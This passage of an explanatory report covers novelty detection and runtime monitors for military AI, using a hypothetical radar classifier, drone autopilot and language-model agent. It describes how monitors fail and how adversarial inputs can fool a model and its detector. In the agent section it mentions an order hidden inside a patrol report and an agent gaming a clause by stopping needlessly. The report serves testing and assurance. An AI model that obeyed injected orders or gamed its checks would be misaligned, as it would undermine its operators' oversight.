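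A *nearest-neighbour* detector stores the features of the training examples and measures the distance from a new input to, say, the fifth-closest of them, rather than to the centre of a class. This suits classes whose features are spread irregularly, such as birds that fly either alone or in flocks. The method needs no further training, according to *Out of distribution data* in the documentation for DataEval, an open-source testing library, but it assumes that inputs with similar features are alike in ways that matter.

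That assumption often fails. Li and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector on the network that had learned airplanes, cats and trucks and represented dogs much like cats. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance.

A second weakness is that the detector counts differences in irrelevant features, even when a few features do separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images themselves to find the most useful directions in the feature space, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that improved detection on one collection of unfamiliar images made it worse on others. A radar team that chose features to detect balloons could therefore make kites harder to detect.

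### Detectors based on disagreement

An *ensemble* is a set of models that developers train separately for the same task. If they disagree about an input, the training data probably did not settle what it is. Engineers measure a model's uncertainty as entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the class shares, and then compute:

disagreement = H(average of the models' shares) − average of the models' H

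Suppose two models classify a track as a drone or a bird. If both give each class 50%, their average is also 50/50. The average and each model have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one model gives 100% to drone and the other gives 100% to bird, the average is the same, but each model's entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The maximum softmax probability of the average is 50% in both cases. Disagreement therefore distinguishes a familiar but ambiguous track from one whose class the training data didn't determine.

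The method fails when the models all make the same mistake. Five classifiers trained on the same recordings, none of which includes a balloon, may all label a balloon "bird". Most methods for measuring a model's uncertainty also learn from data and so share the model's gaps in knowledge, as Doak and Darling point out in *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories.

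More data can make this worse. As familiar examples accumulate, the plausible models disagree less about all inputs, including those unlike any of the examples. Li and colleagues showed this with a related method that estimates the uncertainty in a network's last layer. With more training images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, the method became worse at detecting images of anything else.

The methods also differ greatly in what they need and what they cost to run:

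| Detector | What it needs | Cost for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The classifier's shares | Almost nothing |
| Energy | The raw class scores | One short sum |
| Mahalanobis distance | The features, each class's average, and the spread | One distance per class |
| Nearest neighbour | The features of many stored training examples | A search through the store |
| Ensemble | Several separately trained models | A full run of every model |

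A radar in a ground station may have enough computing power for even the method in the table's last row, but a small drone may not. *Out of Distribution Detection*, a post by Eric Heim and Cole Frank of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that uncertainty-aware models often need more computing power than front-line equipment can spare. Most of the methods in the table are also unusable if the manufacturer won't reveal the model's features or raw scores.

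The first two detectors need class scores, so they work only on classifiers and not on, for example, a model that estimates a drone's speed. LLNL, a US national laboratory, describes research on PAGER, a method for finding failures in models that estimate quantities such as speed.

### Results on benchmarks

The *OpenOOD* benchmark standardises tests of novelty detection for image classifiers. It pairs each of four collections of familiar images, ranging from 10 to 1,000 classes, with "near" and "far" sets of unfamiliar images. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) explains that near sets contain new classes similar in meaning to the familiar ones, while far sets differ substantially in content or type of image, such as handwritten digits for a model trained on photographs of objects. For the radar, a hang-glider might be near and a burst of interference far.

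No detector performs best on every benchmark. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that its method was the only one to rank in the top three on every OpenOOD benchmark, and it treats nearest neighbour and a variant of the Mahalanobis detector as the strongest distance-based competitors. The benchmark's rules allow tuning on unfamiliar examples, and for the ten-class collection the researchers tuned the method with 1,000 such images from 20 categories. A radar team can tune on kites in the same way, but it then knows less about how the detector will perform on objects the team had no examples of.

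Li and colleagues tested several detectors based on class scores on 14 image models, with ImageNet-1k as the familiar data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, the detectors missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average (a measure called FPR95). Detection was worse on text. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was right 96.3% of the time on familiar material, but its detectors missed more than 90% of the examples from two other text collections.

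Larger models improve novelty detection, but slowly. To find the limit, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, this classifier scored an AUROC below 0.95 (1 is perfect) on a hard near set, and ordinary detectors did worse.

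All these figures come from tests on photographs or text, not radar echoes. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) tested detectors on OpenOOD and two newer benchmarks, OpenMIBOOD and ICONIC-444. The researchers retuned the detectors for each benchmark because developers had designed and tuned most of them on natural images. If a manufacturer quotes an OpenOOD score for a radar product, the score shows little more than that the method can work on some other kind of data.

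Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a correct detection. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* includes a "full-spectrum" test, in which altered images of known classes still count as familiar. Flagging a known type of drone in heavy rain would be an error in that test but a success in a test for changed conditions.

When a model must find an object before classifying it, a novelty detector's score can hide the model's failure to find the object at all. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes a common benchmark whose unfamiliar images contain no known classes, so every detection in them counts as incorrect, whether or not it corresponds to a real unknown object. The benchmark scores only the model's detections. If the radar software discards the balloon's echo as noise before forming a track, the miss does not lower the novelty detector's score.

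### Should a monitor look for novelty or for errors?

Guérin and colleagues argue that novelty is the wrong target because an operator wants to know when the classifier is wrong, and novelty is only a stand-in for that. They simulated a perfect novelty detector on 27 collections of unfamiliar images with two networks each, giving 54 scenarios. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones or when an attacker had manipulated them.

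In service the share could be far higher, since unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose the radar classifier mislabels 6% of familiar tracks, roughly the network's error rate in the brightness experiment. On a day with 1,000 familiar tracks and one balloon, a perfect novelty detector would catch only the error on the balloon, one of 61. That error might still matter most, if the misread birds are harmless and the balloon is in a helicopter's path.

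The choice of goal also changes which product looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios and found that they ranked differently at catching novelty than at catching errors. One of the six draws boxes around the features of the training examples and rejects anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors, but not of novel inputs. They also found an easy way to improve this kind of monitor. Leaving out training examples that the model itself gets wrong raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

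Dario and colleagues put the two kinds of monitor side by side in their study of software that finds runways. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the operating domain. The novelty monitor checked four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, against the range in the training data. The error monitor used boxes around the model's internal features. On 2,212 synthetic test images, the results per 1,000 images were:

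| Monitor | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Novelty | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Error | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

The error monitor caught about as many mistakes as the novelty monitor and discarded fewer than half as many correct outputs, which supports Guérin and colleagues. The three monitors caught mostly different mistakes, so using them together more than doubled the number caught. But together they rejected about 408 images in every 1,000, and the model's output was correct for about three-quarters of those. Dario and colleagues conclude that with these monitors, the system is available too little of the time for safety-critical use.

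The novelty monitor did better in a second experiment, which used deliberately degraded images. Under the strongest brightening, the model was wrong on 605 images in 1,000. The error monitor caught only 204 of those mistakes, while the novelty monitor caught them all by rejecting every image. The novelty monitor also rejected nearly every image with the mildest noise, although the model was still right on two in three. Dario and colleagues accept these unnecessary rejections because such conditions are rare, and they recommend running the novelty monitor first and then the error monitor on the images it accepts.

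That experiment is the best reply to the argument for monitoring only for errors. An error monitor that relies on the model's internal features can fail under the same conditions that make the model fail. But a novelty monitor that measures brightness and edges would miss a new kind of object in a well-lit picture. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar inputs when testing an error monitor, so the two sides disagree less about testing than their papers' titles suggest.

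### Can any detector work in general?

Li and colleagues go further, objecting that detectors based on class scores or features don't measure whether an input came from a different source than the training data. Class-score detectors measure whether the model is uncertain which known label to assign, and feature-based detectors measure whether the input is unusual in that particular model's representation. The dog that looks like a cat shows how much these measurements can differ from whether the input came from a different source.

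Li and colleagues also consider the usual remedies. Combining scores with distances helps on some datasets but not on others. Training the model to give low-confidence predictions on a set of sample outliers improves detection of most new classes, but in their test it cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. For the radar, this could mean detecting balloons better but misreading more drones in rain. Li and colleagues argue that for mild changes such as noise, a model that still classifies accurately may serve users better than an alarm.

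Adding a class for "anything else" worked only when the examples in that class resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. A model trained with cups and skyscrapers in that class recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines, one of its known classes.

Another remedy is to ignore the classifier and model the familiar data directly, flagging anything improbable. Li and colleagues illustrate a problem with this using a one-dimensional example, in which familiar values centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, with the same spread. An accurate model of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 on either side, whereas the best detector flags only high values. The familiar data alone can't be used to work out which side the unfamiliar values will fall on.

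The evidence from Li and colleagues rules out trusting an untested detector, but it doesn't show that a detector with known weaknesses is worthless to an operator who otherwise has no warning. A smoke alarm, for example, measures particles in the air rather than fire, and it is useful because people have found out when it goes off and when it doesn't. Li and colleagues also concede that current methods sometimes achieve reasonable results and that training a model on many classes beforehand generally helps.

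The mathematical objection is more general. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an algorithm trained only on familiar data can get ever closer to the best possible detector as the data grow, whatever unfamiliar inputs appear later. It proves that no algorithm can if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Suppose that the unfamiliar objects at one radar base are balloons with echoes like those of slow birds, and at another they are kites with echoes like those of small drones. The best boundary between familiar and unfamiliar echoes differs between the bases, but the training data are identical, so an algorithm has no basis for drawing it differently.

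Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detectors built from fully connected networks, a basic type of neural network, can learn only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital radar has a finite number of possible readings in principle, but the number is so large that meeting this condition offers little reassurance.

However, the same paper shows that some of the conditions behind these proofs do not hold in practice, and that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a universal detector and that different situations need different algorithms.

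Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learning, which roughly means that one amount of training data must suffice for every case, from non-uniform learning, where the amount may vary with the case. Under the non-uniform standard, several of the negative results become positive, and they provide algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. These results are more encouraging for researchers than for testers, who can't tell beforehand how hard the next unfamiliar object will be.

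These objections are a reason to give the radar a detector that does not depend entirely on the classifier's features. A track consists of a few measurements such as speed, height and echo strength, and SEI notes that methods for modelling data directly are most mature when there are few variables. A detector that models these measurements directly could flag an object drifting with the wind at an unusual height, even if the classifier's features place it among the birds. The team would still have to test the detector on real balloons, because it might miss a balloon at a bird's height and speed.

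### What defence research has produced

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded two relevant programmes. SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) was about AI that recognises and adapts to novel situations. Assured Autonomy was about ways to continually assure the safety of vehicles and other machines that contain learned components. Both were research programmes, so neither is evidence that a fielded weapon has a working monitor.

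The Software Engineering Institute's work is closer to military testing. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Heim, 2022), a briefing, presents research on uncertainty in machine learning under a Defense Department contract. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024), a joint effort with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, offers guidance on how to design a system's assessment of its own reliability around the decisions it has to support.

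The institute also set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) with the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. Potomac Officers Club's *Department of Defense to Launch Pilot Center for Evaluating AI Trustworthiness* describes it as a pilot centre to help the armed forces determine how far they can trust AI systems. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the system's actual reliability. For example, an operator with calibrated trust relies on the radar's labels for drones but doubts them for odd objects. CaTE has produced a guidebook for people who develop and test autonomous weapons. The institute also offers Portend, a toolset that simulates gradual changes in a model's data and helps engineers find measures that would detect those changes in operation. Portend is a test tool, but its results could inform the design of a monitor.

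SEI acknowledges that every detector rests on assumptions about what is normal, which are hard to verify for every place a system might go, and that probably no method will catch every unreliable prediction. An adversary may also design inputs to fool both the model and its detector. SEI therefore calls novelty detection a "last line of defense", behind rigorous testing, monitors for known failures, and analysis of the conditions in which the model is reliable. It treats novelty detection as valuable but fallible, whereas the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 view was that risky systems must be able to detect when they have left their domain.

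The CDAO's open-source test tools include DataEval, the library that offers the nearest-neighbour detector. DataEval also offers *autoencoders*, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. They learn to rebuild familiar inputs well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. *Identify out-of-distribution samples*, a short DataEval guide, compares several of these detectors. It lists test engineers among its intended users and includes monitoring as a stage where the methods apply. A programme could use DataEval to check its detector against withheld balloon tracks. To get an alarm in service, engineers would still have to build the chosen method into the radar and show that it runs fast enough there.

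Some commercial products already include novelty detection. Unmanned Systems Technology, a trade publication, describes target-recognition software from Sightline Intelligence that rejects unfamiliar inputs instead of forcing a classification. The publication says this reduces false classifications and increases operator trust. Before relying on such a claim, a programme office should ask for the detection rate, the false alarm rate, and a list of the unfamiliar objects used in the test.

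## Writing a requirement that a tester can pass or fail

Suppose the contract for the radar classifier copies the governability principle and states that the system "shall detect and avoid unintended consequences". Two testers release a balloon near the radar. The classifier labels it a bird and the display hides it, but no helicopter is flying that day and nothing goes wrong. One tester records a pass because there was no bad consequence to avoid. The other records a failure because the software did not flag the balloon and the operator did not notice it.

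The wording supports both of them. It doesn't specify which consequences count, who or what must detect them, how often, or how soon. Testers also cannot stage an unintended consequence on demand, because a test plan can only include what someone has already thought of.

Testers can present a system with an unfamiliar object and check whether it raises an alarm. A testable requirement therefore has to specify the unfamiliar object and the alarm rather than the consequences of the system's actions. This covers less than the full principle, so the programme will have to deal separately with hazards such as falling wreckage.

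### Published guidance and its gap

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) advise engineers to specify a false positive rate at a given true positive rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) similarly calls for quantitative performance objectives, with tolerances where they apply.

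Engineers who follow this advice elsewhere can still neglect it for novelty detection. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out full requirements for a demonstration system that brakes a car for pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. Most of the performance requirements have numbers. For example, the software must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. But the requirement for novelty detection, that the software "shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data", has no rate.

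The SMIRK engineers tested that requirement in 13 scenarios, using spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, and repeated them with small random changes. The car passed if it did not brake, so it could pass without the novelty detector as long as the pedestrian model never classified one of these shapes as a person. The engineers also switched the detector off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable, and the requirement did not rule that out.

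*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a better template, developed for software that keeps a car in its lane. A conventional requirement would be that the software outputs lane positions when the markings are visible. The template adds the operating context, a metric, a threshold, the number of inputs over which to judge performance, a permitted probability of failure and a confidence level. One of the paper's requirements is that the error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive camera frames.

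For errors that persist from frame to frame, Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated that the lane software needed an accuracy of at least 97.3%, but they set the requirement at 88.9%, partly because they were counting on other safeguards in the car. That may be reasonable, but an assessor needs to see the reasoning as well as the number. The template fills a gap in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a widely applicable method for building a safety argument. According to Shahbeigi and colleagues, several of whom also wrote AMLAS, it does not prescribe how to write such requirements.

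Interviews help explain the gap. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, most of them in the car and telecommunications industries. Five had trouble defining metrics for a monitor. Four could see only a model's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier would not reveal more. One worried that a monitor would reject correct detections, and another objected that safety had "moved from the model to the monitor". In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues found that engineers also struggle to specify how a car should detect that it has left its operating domain.

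These complaints suggest that the radar contract should give the government access to the classifier's raw scores, reserve computing power for the monitor, and set a minimum accuracy for the classifier on ordinary tracks while the monitor is running.

### The operating domain and the unfamiliar objects

The declared operating domain determines who is responsible for the balloon. If the contract limits the domain to aircraft, missiles, drones and birds, the contractor can argue that a balloon is outside it. A safer contract defines the domain as any airborne object within 40 kilometres, in any approved radar mode, and separately lists the four classes that the classifier must label.

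Hodge and colleagues illustrate the distinction with software that reads traffic signs in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside the domain but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. A monitor that checked only whether a sign was inside the domain would miss the rare one. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) assigns part of the task to the architecture, which must ensure that a learned component receives only inputs that fit its defined input space and its intended function.

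The requirement should then name the kinds of unfamiliar object and set a pass mark for each, because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) reports how well software identified which animal species were present under new conditions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one version scored 0.77 in fog, 0.29 at night and 0.05 on species that were new to it. These scores measure identification, but novelty detection also varies widely. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a Monopoly-playing agent in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme. When an independent evaluator altered the game partway through a series, the agent's detection rate ranged from 32% to about 90%, depending on the kind of change.

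The contract must also define a false alarm. Guérin and colleagues distinguish between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors. If the monitor flags a drone in heavy rain that the classifier has labelled correctly, it has detected an unfamiliar input but not an error. On a display that already has too many alarms, it makes sense to count that flag as a false alarm.

### How many false alarms to accept

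The numbers in this example are illustrative. The radar handles 10,000 tracks a day, of which 5 are unfamiliar, and the buyer can choose between two settings of the same detector.

| | Sensitive setting | Quiet setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Unfamiliar objects caught per day | 4 | 2.5 |
| Unfamiliar objects missed per day | 1 | 2.5 |
| False flags per day | 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 | 9,995 × 0.001 ≈ 10 |
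| Share of flags that are real | 4 / 104 ≈ 4% | 2.5 / 12.5 = 20% |
| Average time between flags | 14 minutes | Just under 2 hours |

At the sensitive setting, the detector wrongly flags only 1% of familiar tracks, but 25 of every 26 flags are false because familiar tracks outnumber unfamiliar ones by 1,999 to 1. A reader could not work this out from a brochure that quoted only "80% detection with 1% false alarms".

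The buyer is choosing between missed objects and the operator's time. The sensitive setting catches 1.5 more unfamiliar objects a day but raises 90 more false flags, or 60 for each extra catch. If each flag takes two minutes to check, that is two hours of work per extra catch. A commander might accept this where helicopters fly, but not where most unfamiliar objects are plastic bags. The calculation also assumes that the operator keeps checking. If 100 false flags a day lead the operator to ignore the alarm, the less sensitive setting may catch more in practice.

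The requirement should limit the number of false alarms per day as well as the false alarm rate. If traffic triples and the rate stays at 1%, an operator who can handle 100 false alarms a day will get 300, which is too many to handle.

### Deadline, response, records and retests

The deadline for the alarm depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose the balloon's track first appears when a helicopter is 3 kilometres away and approaching at 60 metres a second. That leaves 50 seconds. If the operator needs 20 seconds to warn the crew and the crew needs 20 to turn, the alarm has to come within 10.

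SAIL-ON provides tested ways to measure delay. DARPA's *Program Metrics* includes the share of trials in which the system correctly detects a change, and the average number of changed inputs it receives before detecting it. *NovPhy* (2023), a test built on a physics game, counts a trial as correct only if the agent raises the alarm after the change has begun, so an agent that always raises the alarm scores zero. But DARPA calculates the delay only over correctly detected trials. A detector that misses nine balloons and flags the tenth at once would have a perfect delay score. A contract can close this loophole by counting a late alarm as a miss.

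The contract must also specify the response, because a flag that appears only in a maintenance file would not help the helicopter. For this display, the contract could require showing the track as "unknown" instead of hiding it.

The system should store every track, along with the version of the model that sorted it, since each track is a small amount of data. A log of alarms alone would reveal the false alarms but none of the misses. Adding a random sample of 100 tracks a day would not help much, because an unfamiliar object would appear in it only about once in 20 days.

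Any change to the model, the detector's threshold or the radar's software can change which objects the detector misses, so testers need to repeat the test after each update. This retesting conflicts with the department's desire to update software quickly. In CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, Morgan Dwyer asked whether the Defense Innovation Board's principles should become strict requirements or more flexible features, as agile software methods would suggest. A feature is easy to postpone when a programme is short of time. Testers could retest much more cheaply by replaying recorded tracks through the new software, provided that the contractor has never had the recordings.

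DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), the solicitation for a basic research programme, asks for novelty detection. DARPA built that separation into the programme. It wanted some teams to write software that generates novel situations and others to build AI that recognises and responds to them. The generated situations were not to be easy for the AI teams to predict, and a government team would verify the results.

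### How many trials a claim needs

If a detector's true detection rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that it catches all of n objects is pⁿ. To claim a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that a detector at or below 90% would catch everything no more than 5% of the time:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

Testers therefore need 29 trials with no misses. The number of trials needed is ln(1 − confidence) / ln(required rate), rounded up. To claim a rate of at least 99%, they need 299 trials with no misses.

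These trials have to be independent. Twenty-nine sweeps of one balloon on one afternoon are closer to a single trial, so testers should vary the balloon, the day, the distance and the wind. The claim also covers only the kinds of novelty tested. Trials with balloons provide no evidence about kites, so testing five kinds of novelty takes 145 trials, 29 for each.

Such a test protects the buyer but can be hard on a good contractor. A detector that really catches 99% of each of five kinds would get through all 145 trials without a miss only 23% of the time. Allowing a few misses in a longer test is fairer and protects the buyer just as well:

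| Trials of each kind | Misses allowed | Chance that a 90% detector passes | Chance that a 95% detector passes | Chance that a 99% detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

With 61 trials of each of five kinds, the 99% detector would pass the whole test about 89% of the time, but the test would require 305 trials.

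Trials alone cannot support much stronger claims. Shahbeigi and colleagues require the whole car to have a probability of failure below one in 100 million per hour. By the same reasoning, testers would need about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or some 34,000 years, to show that a car meets this requirement.

### Three drafts

The weak draft resembles what a programme would get by copying the principle:

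> The system shall detect and avoid unintended consequences, using a robust novelty detector where appropriate.

The middling draft has numbers:

> The novelty detector shall have a detection rate of at least 90% and a false alarm rate of no more than 1%.

The strong draft uses illustrative values throughout:

> In any approved radar mode, the system shall display the track of any airborne object within 40 km as "unknown" within 10 seconds of the track's first appearance, unless the object is an aircraft, missile, drone or bird. The government shall test this with 61 independent tracks of each of five kinds of object: free balloons, kites, parachutes, windblown debris, and one kind that it keeps secret. The system shall miss no more than two tracks of each kind, to support a detection rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. A late alarm counts as a miss. Over 30 consecutive days of recorded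 traffic, the system shall average no more than 100 false alarms a day. An alarm on a correctly labelled track counts as a false alarm. The system shall store every track, label and alarm for 90 days, with the model version. After any change to the model, threshold or radar software, the government shall replace any recordings that the contractor has seen and repeat these tests before the new version enters service.

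The table marks what a contractor could get away with under each draft.

| What the contractor does | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies no detector and relies on the operator | Yes | No | No |
| Tests ten objects and reports nine catches | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests five balloons for every kite, and misses half the kites | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sends the alarm to a maintenance file, or sends it too late | Yes | Yes | No |
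| Lets false alarms triple when traffic triples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes the model after passing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trains the detector on the kinds in the test and neglects the rest | Yes | Yes | Partly; the secret kind may expose it |
| Misses a kind of object that nobody put in the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middling draft is less rigorous than it looks, because a detector that catches only 70% of unfamiliar objects would still catch at least nine in about 15% of ten-object tests. The strong draft is expensive and may be impossible to meet. It requires better performance than either setting in the earlier example, and far better than the average for the image detectors that Li and colleagues tested. A buyer who writes "90%" because it sounds safe may get no bids, or a bid from a supplier who expects the requirement to be waived.

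DARPA handled this uncertainty sensibly. It published initial metrics and goals, required each bidder to propose targets and justify them, and planned mid-term evaluations after which it could modify overly ambitious values. A radar programme could do the same with a trial of competing detectors, then fix the numbers in the production contract. If no detector came close to the targets, the buyer would learn this before the radar entered service and could decide to stop hiding birds.

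### Language models and agents

The radar requirement depends on defining what is unfamiliar, which is much harder to do for a language model. Almost every long prompt is new in its exact wording, and the training data are usually too large and too closely guarded for a buyer to check what they contain. A check for unfamiliar wording could also flag harmless prompts and miss dangerous ones, such as an ordinary-looking report with yesterday's coordinates.

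The unit of testing also changes for agents, which take a series of actions. Hodge and colleagues discuss agents that learn from rewards, which have no correct labels to compare their actions with. It may take a sequence of inputs to show that something has changed. A change may affect what the agent observes, as when night falls, or how the world responds to its actions, as when a car's tyres lose grip. The second kind of change may not be visible in any single camera image.

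DARPA's definition of novelty is more useful here because it concerns situations that violate explicit or implicit assumptions, rather than inputs that differ from training data. For example, a hypothetical agent built on a language model reads patrol reports and sends routes to surveillance drones. Its builders could declare that they assume position reports are less than ten minutes old, orders come only from the duty officer, and the map tool returns distances in metres. Testers can break each assumption in turn, for example by hiding an order inside a patrol report. The novelty hierarchy in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), which covers objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events, can help them find other assumptions to test.

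A requirement for this agent might read:

> When a declared assumption fails, the agent shall stop and name that assumption before it sends another route. For each assumption, it shall do this in at least 90% of tasks where the assumption fails, at 95% confidence. It shall stop needlessly in no more than 2% of ordinary tasks.

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) measures detection delay in steps from when a change first becomes observable, and counts false alarms in the unchanged environment. Both measures apply to the drone agent, but a fixed number of steps would make a poor deadline. The agent can read for ten steps without doing harm, but it might do harm in a single step by sending a drone the wrong way. The trial arithmetic also applies, except that 61 runs of one broken task don't count as 61 independent trials.

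An agent could satisfy the detection clause by stopping whenever it was in doubt, so the draft also limits needless stops. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) uses a scoring scheme with a similar effect. An agent earns half a point if it detects a novelty accurately but understands it only well enough to abort the mission, and a full point if it also characterises it successfully.

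Retesting the agent has to cover more kinds of change than retesting the radar. A new instruction, tool or permission can alter the agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same, and a supplier that hosts the model may update it without telling the customer. The contract should fix the model version or require notice before it changes. Ordinary code can check some of the assumptions without relying on the model. For example, it can compare a report's timestamp with the clock and refuse to send a route based on an old report.

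## Deciding what happens after the alarm

Suppose the radar's novelty detector flags the balloon one second after its track appears. The helicopter is still in danger until someone or something acts on the alarm. The second half of the governability principle, the ability to "disengage or deactivate", covers that action, but builders have more options than those two words suggest. The times in this table are illustrative.

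| Response | Who or what triggers it | Time it takes | What the base loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the operator | The monitor raises the alarm and the operator decides | About 20 seconds, most of it the operator's | Some of the operator's attention |
| Withhold the label | The monitor | Under a second | One label |
| Hand over to a simpler program | A switch that the monitor controls | One or two radar sweeps | Accuracy on every track |
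| Stop (the gun holds its fire) | The monitor or the operator | Under a second, but nobody can recall a shot | Its defence, until someone releases the gun |
| Switch off the classifier | The operator or a commander | Seconds, then minutes to restart | Every label |

Withholding the label is the best choice for the balloon. The balloon's track reappears on the display as "unknown", and the classifier keeps sorting everything else. Switching the classifier off would also restore the track, but the display would then show every bird in range as well.

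The gun has fewer options because Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that can't keep an engagement within its limits to end it or request operator input. The gun therefore has to hold its fire at least until the operator responds.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance, the design in the Pentagon's testing guidebook that pairs a learned model with a simpler program, makes the response automatic. In its basic form, the *Simplex architecture*, engineers have thoroughly checked the simpler program, which takes over when the complex one leads the machine towards danger.

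ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, F3269, sets out the design in detail. ASTM is a standards organisation, and it developed the practice with uncrewed aircraft in mind. Suppose a drone has a learned autopilot and must never fly below 100 metres. The design would work like this:

1. An input manager checks the sensor data. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and checks that different measurements agree.
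2. The learned autopilot flies the drone. ASTM calls it the "complex function", meaning a component that nobody has assured to normal aviation standards.
3. A safety monitor continuously compares the drone's height with a trigger threshold, which is set somewhat above 100 metres.
4. If the drone sinks below the threshold, the monitor tells a switch to ignore the learned autopilot and obey a recovery function, here a simple autopilot that levels the drone and climbs.
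5. When the drone is safe again, the monitor may return control to the learned autopilot.

The threshold depends on the delays. If the drone is sinking at 10 metres a second and detection and switching take two seconds, it loses 20 metres in that time. If it drops another 10 metres before it starts to climb, it loses 30 metres in all, so the threshold must be at least 130 metres. ASTM requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

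A higher threshold is safer but takes control away more often when nothing is wrong. ASTM recommends choosing a threshold with an acceptable false alarm rate and writing that rate into the specification. It also tells designers to prevent "chattering", in which control passes rapidly back and forth.

Designers must also compute where the protection applies:

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

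Each R is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown in advance that one of the recovery functions keeps the aircraft safe. Each M is the set in which they have shown that one of the monitors detects the danger. If the drone's monitor works up to 3,000 metres and its recovery autopilot works in winds of up to 15 metres a second, the coverage is flight within both limits. ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system operates only within its coverage.

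Run time assurance is attractive for AI because nobody has to understand the learned component fully. According to Collins Aerospace's slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), that component "may still contain surprises", but the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. The architecture can do this only within what it covers, and ASTM warns designers not to use the method to make up for a badly designed complex function.

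### The F-16's ground collision system

During a training flight, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than eight times the force of gravity (8 g). Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes the instructor calling "Two recover" over the radio as the jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. With less than four seconds left before impact, the jet rolled upright, pulled into a 5 g climb and levelled off.

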